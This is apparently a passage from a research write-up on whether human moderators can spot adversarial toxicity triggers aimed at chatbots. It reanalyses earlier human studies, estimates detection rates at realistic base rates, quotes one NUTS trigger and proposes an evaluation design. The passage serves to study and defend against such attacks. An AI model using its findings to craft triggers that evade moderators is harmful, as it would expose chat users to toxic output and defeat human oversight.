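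Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such pattern for grammar. They reported that participants flagged 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, a result the researchers called surprising. The researchers may have misread the answers. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that the text was correct. If they took "yes" to mean that it had errors, the two figures are swapped, and participants were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

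Other figures in the paper support this. Participants later saw altered texts next to their originals and said whether the alteration had added errors. The attack with the highest error rate in the earlier question (53.8% of texts) had the lowest rate of added errors (16.4%), and the attack with the lowest error rate (23.7%) had the highest rate of added errors (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91, which suggests that one of them counts correct texts instead of errors. The participants also seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more replaced words, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

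Clarity matters more than grammar on either reading. Flagging rates differ by 28 points between texts judged grammatical and texts judged ungrammatical, less than half the difference for clarity. This is a problem for searches that reward only fluency. One of the NUTS triggers, "The accident forced the empty windows shut down", is close to grammatical English, but its meaning is unclear.

Automatic grammar checkers are a poor substitute for human readers. The checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who could see the originals reported added errors in 40.6%. Song and colleagues used two such checkers to argue that their triggers were more natural, but their survey is much better evidence for that.

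### From reviews to conversations

Both studies used texts meant for a classifier, and a $d'$ of about 1 might not carry over to toxicity triggers in a chat, for several reasons. Some would make an attack easier to notice, and others harder.

A chat turn follows earlier messages, so a reader can notice when it doesn't answer the previous one. But people make typing errors, drop words and change the subject, so a careful reader who flags odd turns will flag many innocent ones. UTSC-1 also doesn't replace words in an existing text, so there are no misplaced synonyms to find.

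The participants in both studies knew they were looking for unnatural or altered text, which a moderator reading ordinary logs has no particular reason to expect. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter. Participants read dialogues with patients and judged whether each patient was played by a person or a program. Those without a hint recognised 32.2% of the program's dialogues, and those with a hint recognised 51.7%. Overall accuracy rose from 55.0% to 68.3%. If the two kinds of dialogue were equally common, $d'$ was about 0.3 without the hint and 1.1 with it.

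Even informed readers miss subtle attacks. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew the possible attacks flagged 14% to 100% of attacked model replies, depending on the attack, and 12% of unattacked ones.

Attacks are also rarer in a real log than in a survey. Half of the texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues first showed to each participant were altered. If only 100 of 100,000 messages were attacks, a moderator with the participants' hit and false-alarm rates would flag 60 attacks and about 21,400 ordinary messages. With the same $d'$ but a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary messages, she would catch about ten attacks. At that same 1% rate, the perplexity filter in the earlier example, with $\sigma = 1$ and a $d'$ of 1.41, would catch 18.

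Reading a log also differs from taking part in the chat. In a Turing test, a person chats with someone unseen and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) describes a variant in which other people made that decision by reading the transcripts afterwards. They were less accurate than the people who had held the conversations and could ask whatever they liked. The readers came from a different group of participants, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were no more or less accurate than the human readers on the same transcripts. The researchers had removed transcripts with abusive or racist language, so the experiment leaves out the kind of conversation that a successful toxicity trigger produces.

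### Newer models write better turns

An attacker in 2026 could use a model that writes far better than DialoGPT-small. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used $d'$ to measure how well people distinguish human answers from a model's on two kinds of task. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, $d'$ was 1.36 on one kind and 1.10 on the other. When GPT-5 wrote them, in a second series of studies, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. If human and model answers are equally common, a person with a $d'$ of 0.27 could be right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

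*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also reports that people performed near chance when they had to tell AI teammates from human ones online. A group can score near chance even if a few of its members are good judges, so the researchers calculated a separate $d'$ for each participant. They allowed "not sure" as an answer and left it out of the calculation.

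Both studies were about who wrote a text, whereas a moderator looking for toxicity triggers has to judge what the writer was trying to do. Knowing who wrote a turn can help with this, because one that seems machine-written is suspicious in a chat where the users are supposed to be people. That clue disappears as models improve. A moderator would then have only the content of the message, which reveals little if the wording is harmless.

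A test of the attacks by Mehrabi and colleagues could borrow its design from *LLM Roleplay* (2024), a study of simulated conversations between people and chatbots. Twenty participants each read 40 pairs of dialogues and tried to pick the simulated one in each pair. They also marked the utterance that gave it away, and the researchers recorded how long they took. For toxicity triggers, judges could read attacked and ordinary conversations in random order and mark any turn that looked like an attack, with the defender's reply hidden for half of the judges. With 100 conversations of each kind and one judgement on each, the estimate of $d'$ would have a margin of error of about 0.4. That would be precise enough to distinguish an attack that readers rarely notice, with a $d'$ near 0.3, from one they notice as easily as the older triggers.
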